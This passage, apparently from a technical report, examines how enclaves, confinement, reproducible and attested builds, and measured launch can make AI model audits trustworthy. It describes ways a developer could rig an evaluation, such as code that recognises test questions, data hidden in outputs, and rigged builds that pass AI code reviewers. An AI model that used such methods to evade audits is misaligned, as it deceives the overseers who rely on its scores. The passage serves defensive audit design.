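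WebAssembly is slowest when a program jumps around in memory. It also forbids some shortcuts in floating-point arithmetic. In the protected virtual machine, digit recognition took 2.75 seconds as WebAssembly and 1.49 seconds as an ordinary program compiled with those shortcuts. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, was about 100,000 times slower than 2cVM on a small matrix test, so the sandbox's slowdown is small by comparison.

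These tests used one or two processor cores, at most 4 gigabytes of memory and no GPU, so they provide little evidence about the overhead of running a large language model. A sandboxed engine might use a GPU library outside the sandbox for its heavy arithmetic, but that library would then be part of the trusted base again.

A simpler kind of manifest lists what takes part in a computation without controlling how the parts interact. Thijsman and colleagues put Cocos AI, a platform for private machine learning, in this category. By their account, its computation manifest names the datasets, algorithms and participants, and the attestation can reflect it, but it does not set rules for how data moves between components. (They are describing an alternative to their own system.)

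In an audit, both kinds of manifest could correctly list the inference engine, the harness, the weights and the questions. From a list alone, the auditor would know that the developer's engine is present but not whether it can open the file of questions. The parties would have to read the code to find out, or add their own isolation.

Even 2cVM does not control what travels through the channels it allows. A harness with permission to write a result can hide other information in it, so the limits on output size described earlier still matter. Thijsman and colleagues suggest adding a filter that checks each output before release. They also acknowledge that untrusted code could signal to the outside by delaying its work, which their design does not prevent.

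### Confining code that nobody can read

For an ordinary enclave, I think much of this trimming is pointless if the inference engine stays huge. Replacing Linux with seL4 would remove millions of lines, but if PyTorch and CUDA remain, the reviewers still can't read everything. A leak in the inference engine also exposes the questions no matter how small the kernel is.

If a program is confined so that it cannot send data to the wrong place, its size and trustworthiness matter much less for secrecy. The small kernel then becomes valuable because the parties rely on it to confine the large program.

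Al Sadi and colleagues built MICA, which enforces confinement from below the operating system. Every component runs in its own protected virtual machine, and a firmware layer controls which virtual machines may share memory. Only designated gateways may exchange data with the host. Each component's policy can also restrict what its neighbours connect to, so that data cannot escape through a chain of intermediaries. MICA can block events such as page faults, or remove information from them, to keep a virtual machine from using them to signal to the host. A single attestation report covers all the connected machines and their policies.

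One of their test cases moderates video. An encoder processes the raw footage and passes it to a program that checks for nudity and sends its result to a gateway. The encoder has access to all the footage, but an attacker who takes it over can write only to the next stage. An audit could work similarly, with questions going to the model, answers going to a scoring program, and only the score reaching the gateway.

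MICA added 3,723 lines to Arm's firmware monitor, an increase of 7 percent, but it cut the application code that users had to trust by a factor of roughly two to three. Start-up took 2 to 4 percent longer, plus about 1.5 seconds to upload and check a policy. These increases are modest, but processors with the necessary Arm features are not yet widely available, so the study used emulation. The functional tests had only 3 gigabytes of memory and did not demonstrate MICA with a GPU. MICA also leaves timing channels open.

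Like the allowlist for redacted code, confinement can protect secrets without ensuring that the score is correct. Al Sadi and colleagues assume that each component works as advertised, which an auditor may doubt.

Chantasantitam and colleagues address part of this problem with EVOLVE, a system that checks whether the requested model actually produced an answer. Suppose a machine holds a large model and a small one, and an attacker exploits a bug to send requests to the small one. The launch measurements would still match, because the attack happened after launch. EVOLVE gives each model its own section of memory. It also modifies the program so that a monitor checks every jump whose destination is chosen at run time and every memory write except those to the stack. If code outside the requested operation writes to the answer, the monitor records a violation. The chip then signs a report covering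 hashes of the input and output and the monitor's record.

On average, requests took 1.07 times as long for a decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network. The prototype runs directly on firmware, without Linux, so adapting a GPU inference engine to it would take considerable work. EVOLVE detects interference with the approved operation but not dishonesty within it. If the developer's approved code contains a branch that recognises test questions, the monitor will still report a clean run.

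Even when confinement protects the secrets, the auditor still has to read the code that turns a question into a score. The developer can reduce this work by using a fixed release of a public inference engine, so that the auditor reads only the developer's changes and relies on outside scrutiny for the rest. A developer that has written its own engine has to show the auditor much more code, or ask the auditor to accept a score that depends on code nobody outside the company has read.

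## Reproducible builds: from reviewed source to a known hash

The developer and the auditor review source code because people can read it, but the enclave runs an image built from that code. A compiler turns the source into machine instructions, and other tools pack these with libraries and an operating system into the image, which is the file the machine loads. The chip hashes the image, not the source. Both parties can therefore approve every line of the harness and still not know whether the hash in the attestation report comes from an image built from that code.

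Attackers exploited this gap in 2020, when they took over the build server of SolarWinds, which makes network management software, and added their own code to the company's updates. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the source repository never changed and that investigators found the malicious code only by examining the build machines. Even a careful review of all of SolarWinds' source would have missed it.

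A reproducible build lets the auditor build the approved source on its own computer and use the resulting measurement as its reference value. If the enclave reports the same measurement, it doesn't matter who built the image or whether their server was compromised. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) describe this arrangement in *Dstack* for a key-management service from their company, Phala Network. The company publishes the source, builds it reproducibly and records the program's hash on a public blockchain. Each server's enclave has to match that hash.

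The rebuild has to start from the files that people reviewed. In 2024, an attacker put part of a back door for XZ Utils, a compression package used on Linux, into the release archive but not into the public repository. Rebuilding the package from that archive would have reproduced the back door.

### Why honest builds differ

Most software differs from one build to the next, even when the source is the same. Suppose the harness prints its version and its build time, which the compiler fills in. If the developer builds it at 14:05:01 and the auditor at 14:05:02, the two programs differ by one character. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives a hash beginning 6b86b273 for the character 1 and d4735e3a for the character 2. Changing one character in an image of several gigabytes has the same effect, so the auditor's reference value looks nothing like the measurement in the report.

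The auditor then knows that something differs, but can't tell from the hash whether the cause is a one-second difference in a timestamp or a back door.

*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual causes of non-reproducible builds, most of them from earlier work by Lamb and Zacchiroli. Engineers know how to deal with all of these causes.

| Cause | How it changes the program | Remedy |
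| --- | --- | --- |
| Timestamps | The compiler or a packaging tool writes the current time into the file. | Remove the timestamp, or set it to a fixed value such as the date of the last source change. |
| Build paths | The compiler records the folder in which it ran. | Always build in the same folder, or tell the compiler to replace the path (GCC has an option for this). |
| File order | Different file systems list the same folder in different orders, so the tools join the pieces differently. | Sort the list of files first. |
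| Archive metadata | Archives store each file's owner and modification time. | Set these fields to fixed values. |
| Compiler randomness | Some compilers invent random names or identifiers. | Give the compiler a fixed random seed. |
| Uninitialised memory | A tool writes out memory that it never filled, with whatever was there before. | Fix the bug in the tool. |
| Unpinned dependencies | The build downloads the newest version of a library, which changes from week to week. | Specify the exact version and hash of every input, and keep copies. |

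Most of the effort goes into applying the remedies to every package in the image, including those that others maintain. Debian, a large Linux distribution, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. According to project figures cited by Hugenroth and colleagues, the share of packages Debian could not reproduce fell from 6.1 percent in the 2017 release to 2.0 percent in the 2023 release.

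This is another reason to keep the guest small. If each package independently had a 2 percent chance of failing to reproduce, a guest with 30 packages would have about a 55 percent chance of reproducing in full, and one with 300 would have about a 0.2 percent chance. The real odds are probably better, because the most widely used packages get the most attention. The parties can also use Debian's compiled packages as they are and pin them by hash, but then they must trust Debian's build servers for that part of the image.

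When a rebuild almost matches, the auditor can ask for the developer's image and compare the two files byte by byte. If the only differences are timestamps, the auditor can reasonably accept the hash of the developer's image as the reference value. This requires care, because changing one instruction can disable a security check. The fallback is sensible for a handful of differences if somebody can explain each one, but not for thousands.

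### Pinning the inputs

Docker is popular for this kind of work because it packages a program with the libraries it needs. A Dockerfile names a starting image and lists the commands to run on it. But a command such as "install Python" fetches whatever version the package server offers that day, so two people who follow the same Dockerfile a month apart can easily get different images.

A stricter Dockerfile can identify the base image by its hash and install packages from a dated archive. But Docker does not require this, and one forgotten line can make the build unreproducible.

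Nix, a package manager, identifies every outside input by hash and normally runs each build in a sandbox that contains only the declared inputs, so a build that relies on an undeclared library on the developer's laptop fails immediately. Bazel, a build tool developed at Google, also sandboxes each step and tracks the hashes of its inputs, but users have to configure it to pin the compiler and other tools. The Yocto Project assembles a complete Linux image from recipes that fix the version of each component, so it is well suited to building a cut-down guest.

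Pinned inputs do not guarantee identical outputs. A compiler with a fixed version number can still write the build time into the program, so the other remedies in the table remain necessary. These tools mainly provide a complete list of what went into the build, and without that list an outsider can hardly begin to reproduce it.

### How many enclave programs can be rebuilt

In 2026, Wilde and colleagues published the first systematic study of whether outsiders can rebuild real enclave software. They collected 115 deployments from a community list on GitHub and the Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces. Of these, 95 used Intel's SGX, 15 used AMD's SEV-SNP and three used Intel's TDX. The technology used by the other two was unspecified.

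Eighty-eight of the 115 could not be tested. Fifty-nine had published source code but no reference value or released program to compare it with. Seven had published a reference value or a released program but no source code, and 22 had published none of these.

That left 27 deployments. The researchers compiled 25 without help, but the other two needed software that was no longer available. Seven produced the expected measurement from public instructions alone, including the service that the messaging app Signal uses to find a user's contacts. Three more matched after their developers supplied missing details. The researchers therefore reproduced ten of the 115 deployments, or 37 percent of the 27 they could test.

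None of the 31 academic projects was reproducible, which is unsurprising for prototypes. Among the other 84, the rate depended on the main build system:

| Main build system | Projects | Reproduced | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nix, Bazel or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| Prebuilt Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| None specified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

The differences are statistically significant (p = 0.012), but they are weak evidence that switching to Nix would make a project's builds reproducible. A team that chooses Nix probably already cares about reproducibility. The study also counts a project as a failure if it published no source or no reference value, as 58 of the 84 did, whatever tools it used. The 5.3 percent therefore largely reflects companies that never tried to let outsiders check.

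The choice of enclave technology mattered less. Four of the 14 non-academic SEV-SNP deployments were reproducible, compared with six of 65 for SGX and none of three for TDX, but these differences could be due to chance. AI audits on GPUs need the virtual-machine designs (SEV-SNP and TDX), and the study has few examples of these.

The failures that the researchers could explain mostly had mundane causes. Version 5.0.6 of CCF, Microsoft's framework for running a shared ledger in enclaves, compiled without trouble but gave the wrong measurement, because Microsoft's automated build server had embedded the path of its build folder in the original program. Once Microsoft disclosed the path, the measurement matched. A later version for SEV-SNP comes with rebuild instructions, and the researchers reproduced it without help.

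Gramine, the library operating system for SGX, took more work. Its documentation named Ubuntu 22.04 as a platform, but a build on Ubuntu did not match the official release. To get a match, the researchers had to learn the details of the release environment from the developers and recreate it on Debian 11, with the same dependencies, compiler options and environment variables. Even the developers of Ternoa, a blockchain project, did not know all the dependencies that had gone into their release.

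For 11 projects, the developers did not reply and the cause is still unknown. The researchers examined two of these in detail. Mystikos, which runs Linux programs in SGX, gave different results in different folders and on different file systems. The researchers recovered the original folder from the published program and rebuilt Mystikos there, but the result still did not match. MobileCoin, a payment network, gave the same measurement whatever the researchers varied, but it differed from the official one. A developer who gets the same hash from two builds on one machine has therefore not shown that anyone else can get it.

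(Phala Network was also among the companies that did not reply. The researchers could not reproduce its older SGX software, which is a different product from the one Zhou and colleagues describe.)

To find out why so few projects were reproducible, the researchers interviewed 12 maintainers of SGX projects. Only one called reproducibility a priority and would hold back a release that failed the test. Eight gave it little or no priority. Several had not thought of it as a security matter, and seven took "reproducible" to mean that other people could repeat published results. One maintainer said companies "know this is a problem, but they don't care about this".

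Half of the 12 participants worked in academia, and people who agree to discuss reproducibility may be more interested in it than most, so it could be an even lower priority elsewhere. Six complained that they did not control their build environment, which often belongs to another team. The maintainer who treated reproducibility as a priority said that customers like the idea until they learn what checking involves, and then settle for a ticked box on a checklist.

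In the interviews, one team said it had assigned an employee to reproducible builds for five to six weeks and still expected to put much effort into them afterwards. Another said they had taken 5 to 10 percent of its development budget over the years. These are modest amounts for a frontier AI company, though an inference engine may well be harder to build reproducibly than the projects in the study. One maintainer thought that reproducing an entire protected virtual machine was practically impossible, but the four SEV-SNP successes are evidence against this.

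### Parts that outsiders cannot rebuild

Some images contain things that only their makers can produce. Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential contracts, publishes the source of its SGX software but signs the production enclave with a key that it does not disclose. Wilde and colleagues built version 1.14.0 and got a measurement that differed from the production enclave's, which the developers confirmed outsiders cannot reproduce. Users can read the published code but have to trust the company that the enclave is running it.

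The researchers had more success with a newer Secret Network product for protected virtual machines. They reproduced its SEV-SNP measurement, but only two of the five TDX measurements matched, and the developers did not explain the mismatches.

Signatures are hard to make repeatable in the way that compilers can be. Hugenroth and colleagues explain that typical signature algorithms use a fresh random number for each signature, and that a predictable number can reveal the private key. Their example is phone firmware that includes a signed boot loader, where the signature affects everything built after it. Even if the algorithm always gave the same signature for the same input, the auditor could not reproduce it without the private key.

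But the signature is not secret, so the developer can publish it as an input to the build. The auditor then rebuilds the unsigned part, checks that the signature is valid for it, inserts the signature and builds the rest.

An auditor cannot reproduce an image that contains a private key without being given the key. It is better to leave the key out of the image. Nginx-SGX and MongoDB-SGX, enclave versions of a web server and a database, generate a new certificate during every build, so no two builds have the same measurement. They could instead receive their certificates after attestation. In Trask and colleagues' design, the enclave creates its own keys after it starts, so everyone can build an identical image.

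NVIDIA's closed CUDA libraries are a harder problem, because the auditor has no source to rebuild them from. The parties can at least download the same files from NVIDIA and pin them by hash. A matching rebuild then shows that the developer has not substituted an altered library. The match doesn't show what the library does, but to hide malicious code there, a hostile developer would need NVIDIA's help or have to plant the code in a file that many other companies also use.

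The image usually does not include the processor and GPU firmware. The manufacturer signs this firmware and publishes its expected measurements. Here too, the parties can check that they have the same version as everybody else, but they must trust the manufacturer about its contents.

The developer may not be willing to share all of the source code for its own inference engine. The auditor then can't repeat the build, but an attested build, in which an enclave compiles the code, may help.

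### Thompson's compiler attack

A matching rebuild also depends on the compiler. Ken Thompson showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler could insert a back door that appears in no source code.

In Thompson's attack, the attacker first changes the compiler's source so that the compiler recognises the login program and adds a secret password whenever it compiles that program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source would see this change, so the attacker adds a second one, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both changes into the new copy. The attacker then compiles this version once and restores the original source. The source is now clean, but the compiled compiler inserts both changes into every later version of the compiler built with it.

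Reproducible builds do not detect an infected compiler. If the developer and the auditor both use it, they get the same infected program with the same hash, so the comparison passes.

David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) proposes a test. Suppose the parties suspect their copy of compiler A, which an earlier run of A built from its published source. They also have a compiler B of unrelated origin.

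1. They compile A's source with B. The result, A1, has different machine instructions from A, because B translates code in its own way. But it should behave as A's source specifies.
2. They compile A's source again, this time with A1, and call the result A2.
3. They compare A2 with their original copy of A.

If A has not been tampered with, A and A1 implement the same source code. They must give the same output when they compile the same program, so A2 will be bit-for-bit identical to A. If A contains Thompson's tricks, A2 will lack them and the comparison will fail.

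B only has to translate A's source correctly and be free of the same attack. It need not be a good compiler or trustworthy in general. To pass the test, an attacker must also infect B with something that recognises A's source, and the parties can choose B in secret. A must compile deterministically, since otherwise honest copies would differ too. The test shows only that A matches its source, so somebody still has to read that source.

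This attack is probably a minor concern for an AI audit. A developer who wants to rig a score has easier options, such as hiding a branch in code that the auditor has agreed not to read. As a simple precaution, the auditor can get its compiler from a public source instead of from the developer. Many inference engines also compile GPU code when they start, so their compilers are part of the image and need pinning like any other library. Wheeler's test requires source code, so it can't be applied to the closed parts of NVIDIA's compiler.

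### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The British government has already tried to check that equipment from the Chinese company Huawei runs the same source code that was inspected. In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff held high-level British security clearances and examined the company's source code for weaknesses. From 2014, a board chaired by the government's senior cyber security official oversaw the work and reported on it every year.

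The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligations in providing assurance that risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) offered only limited assurance and gave two reasons that concern the source code. First, Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only a subset of the code in its repositories. When it delivered everything again in 2017, every new package contained more code than before. Second, Huawei could not build its products repeatably, so nobody could show that the inspected source matched the programs in British networks.

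Huawei and the centre tried to fix this for four products and, after considerable effort, succeeded with one. But British operators could not install that version because it depended on software versions their networks did not have (HCSEC Oversight Board, *Annual Report 2019*, 2019). By March 2019, the centre had not finished validating any of the other three.

The 2019 report describes several defects in the build process. Machines that should have been clean at the start of a build contained files left over from earlier ones. Some compilers were out of support and gave different results from run to run. Components with the same version number differed significantly. British officials had first demanded better management of these matters in 2010, and Huawei had rejected the centre's findings about them in 2016. The officials attributed the defects to poor engineering rather than to the Chinese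 state, and concluded that Huawei should redesign the build process from scratch.

The centre asked only for "binary equivalence" rather than identical files, so differences were allowed if somebody could explain them. Its staff could compare two programs and decide that a discrepancy was harmless, whereas an enclave's measurement either matches or doesn't.

By the end of 2019, the centre had verified eight product builds, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), but each was still a special project and officials doubted that Huawei would keep it up. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported that eight builds met the standard in 2020 and that Huawei had promised to meet it for all carrier products sold in the UK from December of that year. This progress mattered less by then because the government had announced in July 2020, after new American sanctions, that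 Huawei equipment would be removed from the country's 5G networks by 2027.

The centre had about 40 staff, a secure building and the backing of a government that could restrict Huawei's sales, and it still took nine years to verify eight builds. An AI auditor will usually have less time and much less leverage, so it should ask the developer for a successful rebuild before its staff start reading code. Otherwise they may spend weeks reviewing a program that is not the one in the enclave.

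## Building and checking secret code inside an enclave

An auditor cannot rebuild a program whose source is secret. Even with the source, rebuilding may be impractical if the developer's inference engine compiles to a different program each time. An attested build avoids both problems. A compiler inside an enclave turns the source into a program, and the chip signs a statement that links the source's hash to the program's hash. The auditor checks this statement instead of repeating the build.

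The method relies on a field in every attestation report, 64 bytes long on SEV-SNP and TDX, that software in the enclave can fill with any data. The chip signs this field together with the measurements. If the auditor recognises the measurements as those of a build program it trusts, it can also trust the hashes that the program put in the field.

### From source snapshot to signed statement

Hugenroth and colleagues, who use the name "attestable build", made a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. A build has five steps.

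1. A control program outside the enclave starts a new enclave from a public base image, which contains an operating system, compilers and a small supervisor called the Enclave Client. Anyone with the image can calculate the measurements that the enclave should report.
2. The Enclave Client starts a sandbox inside the enclave.
3. The sandbox downloads a snapshot of the source repository, including the build instructions, and gives its hash to the Enclave Client before any of the downloaded code runs. The Enclave Client accepts a source hash only once.
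4. The build runs in the sandbox, which then gives the Enclave Client the hash of the finished program.
5. The Enclave Client obtains a signed report that covers the base image, the source hash and the program hash. The developer publishes the report with the program, and the enclave shuts down.

The sandbox is necessary because a build script can run any command, while the measurements cover only what the enclave loaded at the start. Without a sandbox, a hostile script could compile a rigged harness and then replace the recorded source hash with that of a clean version. The program hash needs no such protection, because a false one won't match the program that later runs in the evaluation, and the auditor will reject it.

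For their tests, Hugenroth and colleagues picked five packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible, including the text editor Neovim. They also built the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and four smaller programs. None of the source code needed changes.

| Set-up | All eleven projects | Clang alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox on an ordinary machine | 82 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Enclave with a standard sandbox | 94 minutes (+14%) | 63 minutes (+18%) |
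| Enclave with a hardened sandbox | 134 minutes (+62%) | 79 minutes (+48%) |

Each enclave also took about 42 seconds to start. The bottom row is the relevant one because an auditor who suspects the developer should insist on the hardened sandbox, which intercepts every request the build makes to the operating system. Some small builds slowed down much more (iPXE, a program for starting computers over a network, went from 53 seconds to 196), but even that delay is trivial compared with weeks of code review.

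Attested builds would suit an auditor who is allowed to read the source on the developer's premises but not to copy it. The auditor could hash the files there, on a computer it trusts, and later look for the same hash in the signed statement. The staff of the Huawei centre read source code for years without being able to confirm, for most products, that the software was built from that code.

### Kettle and confidential builds

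Hugenroth and colleagues note that an enclave could keep source code secret, but this was not their goal. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes an open-source build system from the company Confidential.ai that has an optional mode for secret source. Kettle runs on SEV-SNP and TDX, so its signatures trace back to AMD or Intel. The Nitro prototype's signatures trace back to Amazon, and users also have to trust Amazon's hypervisor.

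In the confidential mode, the developer sends a random number with its request for a build machine. The host enters the number in a field that the chip records before the virtual machine starts. The virtual machine then creates a key pair for an encrypted connection and returns a report containing the random number and a hash of the public key. The developer checks that the measurement belongs to a genuine Kettle release, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the hash matches the key. It sends the source only after these checks pass, over a connection that ends inside the virtual machine, so the host sees only encrypted data.

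After the build, Kettle requests a second report covering the hash of a provenance document, which lists the source version, the dependencies, the compiler and the finished programs. Kettle also combines the hashes of all the inputs into a tree, which lets developers prove that they used a particular release of PyTorch without revealing the names of their internal packages.

Kettle does not yet have the inner sandbox, which Arko and Asad list as future work. Without it, a hostile build script may be able to interfere with the program that writes the provenance document. A company that only wants protection from its cloud provider can accept this risk. In an audit, however, the developer writes the build script and may have a reason to cheat, so I would not rely on the current version for audits.

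Another weakness is that Kettle identifies source code by its Git hashes. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, normally uses SHA-1, an old hash function, and researchers have made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Kettle records two hashes, one for the commit (the saved version) and one for its tree of files, which Arko and Asad argue reduces the danger. But Git calculates the tree's hash from the files' hashes and the commit's hash from the tree's, so replacing a file with another that has the same hash would change neither. Git tries to detect such files, but it would be safer to hash every file with a newer function, as Arko and Asad propose.

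### Imamura's audit certificates

An attested build of secret source shows that some source code produced the program, but nobody outside the company knows what that code does. In October 2026, Imamura proposed adding a second enclave, which examines the same source with automated tools and signs their findings. (The paper's title, *Attestable Audit*, is easy to confuse with *Attestable Audits* by Schnabl and colleagues, who evaluate models.)

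Write H(x) for the hash of x, and M(program) for the measurement that a chip will report when it loads the program. The two enclaves produce these records:

- Build record = ( H(source), H(build configuration), M(program) )
- Audit record = ( H(source), H(build configuration), H(auxiliary input), audit configuration, verdict )

Each enclave puts the hash of its record in the blank field of an attestation report. The record and the report together form a certificate.

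The build configuration, which includes settings such as compiler options, appears in both records because the same source can produce different programs under different settings. The auxiliary input is secret material that a tool needs, such as a mathematical proof that the code never opens a network connection. The audit configuration is public and contains, for example, a scanner's rules or the prompts for an AI reviewer. The source, the build configuration and the auxiliary input appear only as hashes, which reveal nothing unless the hidden file is so short or predictable that an outsider can guess it and check the guess against the hash.

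The auditor first verifies both signatures and checks that the reports come from a builder and a scanner whose measurements it recognises. It then checks that the two records have the same source hash and build-configuration hash. Finally, it compares M(program) with the measurement from the enclave where the evaluation will run.

Suppose a developer has a clean inference engine and a rigged one that recognises test questions. The clean engine's source has the hash 4c1a, and its program has the measurement 7f3b. The rigged engine's source hash and program measurement are b276 and d805. (Real hashes are much longer.) Both engines use the same build configuration.

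| What the developer does | Build certificate | Audit certificate | Running program | Auditor's finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs the clean engine | 4c1a gives 7f3b | 4c1a, no problems | 7f3b | Everything matches |
| Runs the rigged engine with the clean engine's certificates | 4c1a gives 7f3b | 4c1a, no problems | d805 | Wrong program |
| Also gets a build certificate for the rigged engine | b276 gives d805 | 4c1a, no problems | d805 | Wrong source |

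The developer could change 4c1a to b276 in the audit record, but the record's hash would then differ from the one the chip signed. To make the hashes match, the developer would have to submit the rigged source to the scanner, and the attack would work only if the scanner missed the branch.

Imamura also applies the idea to model weights. An enclave would run a benchmark on the weights and sign the score, and a server with public code would later report the hash of the weights it had loaded. Customers could then confirm that the model answering them is the one the enclave benchmarked.

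The prototype does far less than the design describes. It takes a Python script, checks the syntax, runs a scanner called Bandit that looks for common security mistakes, and signs the findings together with the script's hash. It generates certificates but doesn't build programs or check a certificate against a running program.

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) provides better evidence that enclaves can handle heavier jobs of this kind. It describes a working system from Nokia Bell Labs that certifies properties of confidential datasets, models and software. On a protected machine with an H100, the system built a Linux kernel in about 59 minutes. It ran GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, on a model with 135 million parameters in about 65 minutes. It also checked one of NVIDIA's CUDA images for known vulnerabilities in under eight minutes. The paper does not report how long these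 jobs take outside an enclave, so the figures show that the work is feasible but not how much the protection slows it down.

### Valid certificates for a dishonest program

A builder with a malicious compiler still signs correct hashes. Imamura acknowledges that this defeats the scheme even though the chip has measured the compiler, and relies on public inspection of the builder to prevent it.

Inspection has to cover more than the compiler. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes an implant in strip, a small utility that removes unneeded information from a program after compilation. Like Thompson's infected compiler, the implant survives a rebuild from clean source with the same tools. Wheeler's double-compiling test examines compilers, so it would miss the implant. An attested build would miss it too, because an infected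 strip in the base image becomes part of the expected measurement. But if somebody finds the implant later, they can use the signed statements to identify the programs that the infected image built.

The secret build configuration seems to me a more immediate danger. If it can contain arbitrary commands, a developer could submit clean source with a configuration that ignores the source and downloads a finished, rigged program. The scanner would find nothing wrong with the source, and all the hashes would match. To prevent this, either the builder must cut off the network and accept only a narrow set of options, or the scanner must examine the configuration as well as the source. Cutting off the network is not enough on its own, because the configuration could contain the rigged program.

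The reliability of a "no problems found" verdict also depends on the tool that produced it, and Imamura leaves the auditor to decide how much to trust each verdict. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the code has the stated property, provided that the assumptions hold. A clean fuzzing run means only that nothing went wrong on the inputs it tried. Bandit searches for known risky patterns, so it would not flag a line that multiplies the failure rate by 0.9. A scan of the developer's own source may also skip libraries such as PyTorch.

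AI reviewers are probably less reliable here than in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. The audit configuration is public, so a developer with access to the same model can privately test rigged code against the same prompts until it passes, then publish only the favourable verdict. Outsiders also can't check for hidden instructions to the reviewer, because they never see the source. I think certificates make more sense for narrow checks with a definite answer. The allowlist check in syft-restrict is a good candidate, although it protects the secrets and not the score.

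### Trust compared with rebuilding and zero-knowledge proofs

Attested builds do not remove the need for reproducible builds, because the builder itself must first be built. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first base image reproducibly, from as little existing code as possible. Kettle already has an image that anyone can rebuild from public source to confirm its measurement. Imamura would also accept a builder that is available only as a compiled program. The auditor can calculate the expected measurement from the compiled file, but a back door is much harder to find there than in source code. Either way, preparing one public image that many companies can share takes far less work than making every company's engine reproducible.

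A zero-knowledge proof can replace the chip's signature. It shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the secret inputs, and nobody could forge it by stealing a key from a chip. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) considers using these proofs for compilers, so a developer could prove that a given program came from compiling particular source code with a particular compiler.

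The obstacle is overhead, which grows with the complexity of the computation. Imamura considers current general-purpose systems impractical for a full software build, a fuzzing campaign or an AI review on a GPU. Some of the more efficient proof systems also need several parties to run a set-up procedure that everyone else must trust.

| | Reproducible build | Attested build | Zero-knowledge proof |
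| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can check a program with secret source | Only people who have the source | Anyone with the certificate | Anyone with the proof |
| Hardware to trust | The computer that repeats the build | The chip maker and the build machine's chip | The checker's own computer |
| Compiler and tools | Must be honest | Must be honest | Must be honest |
| Main cost | Making every build identical | Builds that took 14 to 62 percent longer in tests | Generating the proof |

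The parties to an enclave audit already trust a chip maker to protect the evaluation, so an attested build on the same kind of chip doesn't require them to trust another company. But it makes a stolen signing key more damaging, because someone who extracts one could forge the build certificate as well as the evaluation's own report. Imamura warns that people with physical access to a machine can extract a key cheaply, so the developer should certainly not host the builder. Imamura recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud company, host it instead.

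To avoid relying on one chip maker, Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build in three enclaves, on chips from three manufacturers. The auditor accepts the program only if all three results match, so a forger would have to defeat all three enclaves. This brings back the work of making the build reproducible, so it is probably most worthwhile for the shared builder image.

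## Measured launch: how the processor records what was loaded

The developer and the auditor now have a reference value and need a measurement from the enclave to compare with it. They can't rely on the running software alone for this measurement, because a rigged harness could return the clean harness's hash. Measured launch hashes each program and records the result before the program starts, so a rigged harness is recorded before it can do anything.

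### From power-on to the harness

Zhou and colleagues describe a launch on Intel's TDX, which the Gemini pilot also used. Their system, dstack, runs Docker containers. Intel's white paper on TDX describes the first step of the launch.

1. The server's hypervisor calls a loader from Intel. The loader checks Intel's signature on the TDX module, the software that manages protected virtual machines, and records the module's hash and version number in hardware registers.
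2. The TDX module loads the guest firmware and puts its hash in a register called MRTD.
3. The firmware sets up the virtual processors, memory and devices, and records this configuration in RTMR0, the first of four runtime measurement registers. It then loads the Linux kernel and records its hash in RTMR1.
4. The kernel unpacks a small temporary file system, whose tools mount the main read-only file system and record its measurement in RTMR2.
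5. Programs on the main file system hash the application images into RTMR3 and start them. In an audit, these images would include the harness.

Each program in the chain records a hash of the next. Firmware that recorded a false hash for the kernel would have to differ from the firmware the parties approved, and its MRTD value would differ too. The parties rely on Intel for the first measurement in the chain.

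If the operator starts a malicious kernel anyway, RTMR1 already contains the kernel's hash, and the kernel cannot clear the register or set it to a chosen value. Linux kernel documentation (2025) lists MRTD as read-only, and writing to a runtime register only adds to what is there. The kernel could restart the machine to empty the registers, but the new launch would be recorded in the same way.

### The extend rule

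Adding to a register follows one formula:

new register = H(old register || hash of the new item)

The two bars mean that the computer joins the values end to end before hashing them. On TDX, H is SHA-384, which produces 48-byte hashes, and the runtime registers start at zero, according to enclaive's *Attestation Report*.

To illustrate the rule with small numbers, suppose every hash has four digits, and H joins two of them into an eight-digit number, divides it by 7,919 and keeps the remainder. The firmware, kernel and harness have the hashes 9214, 3568 and 7041, and all three go into one register that starts at 0000.

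- Firmware: 0000 and 9214 make 00009214, which leaves 1295.
- Kernel: 1295 and 3568 make 12953568, which leaves 6003.
- Harness: 6003 and 7041 make 60037041, which leaves 3102.

The parties therefore expect 3102. The table shows what they would get from three other launches.

| Launch | After item 1 | After item 2 | Final value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware, kernel, harness | 1295 | 6003 | 3102 |
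| Rigged harness (hash 2386) | 1295 | 6003 | 6366 |
| Altered kernel (hash 8805), approved harness | 1295 | 3321 | 4755 |
| Harness before kernel | 1295 | 1557 | 4814 |

A rigged harness could try to correct the register from 6366 to 3102 by adding one more item. With this toy function, a little arithmetic finds an item that works (3943). Nobody knows a feasible way to find such an item with SHA-384, so the record is permanent.

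A checker can't tell from the final register value which item changed, so the machine can keep an event log, a list of everything that went into the register. The log needs no protection of its own because the checker repeats the calculation from the logged hashes. If somebody has edited the log, the result won't match the value that the chip signed.

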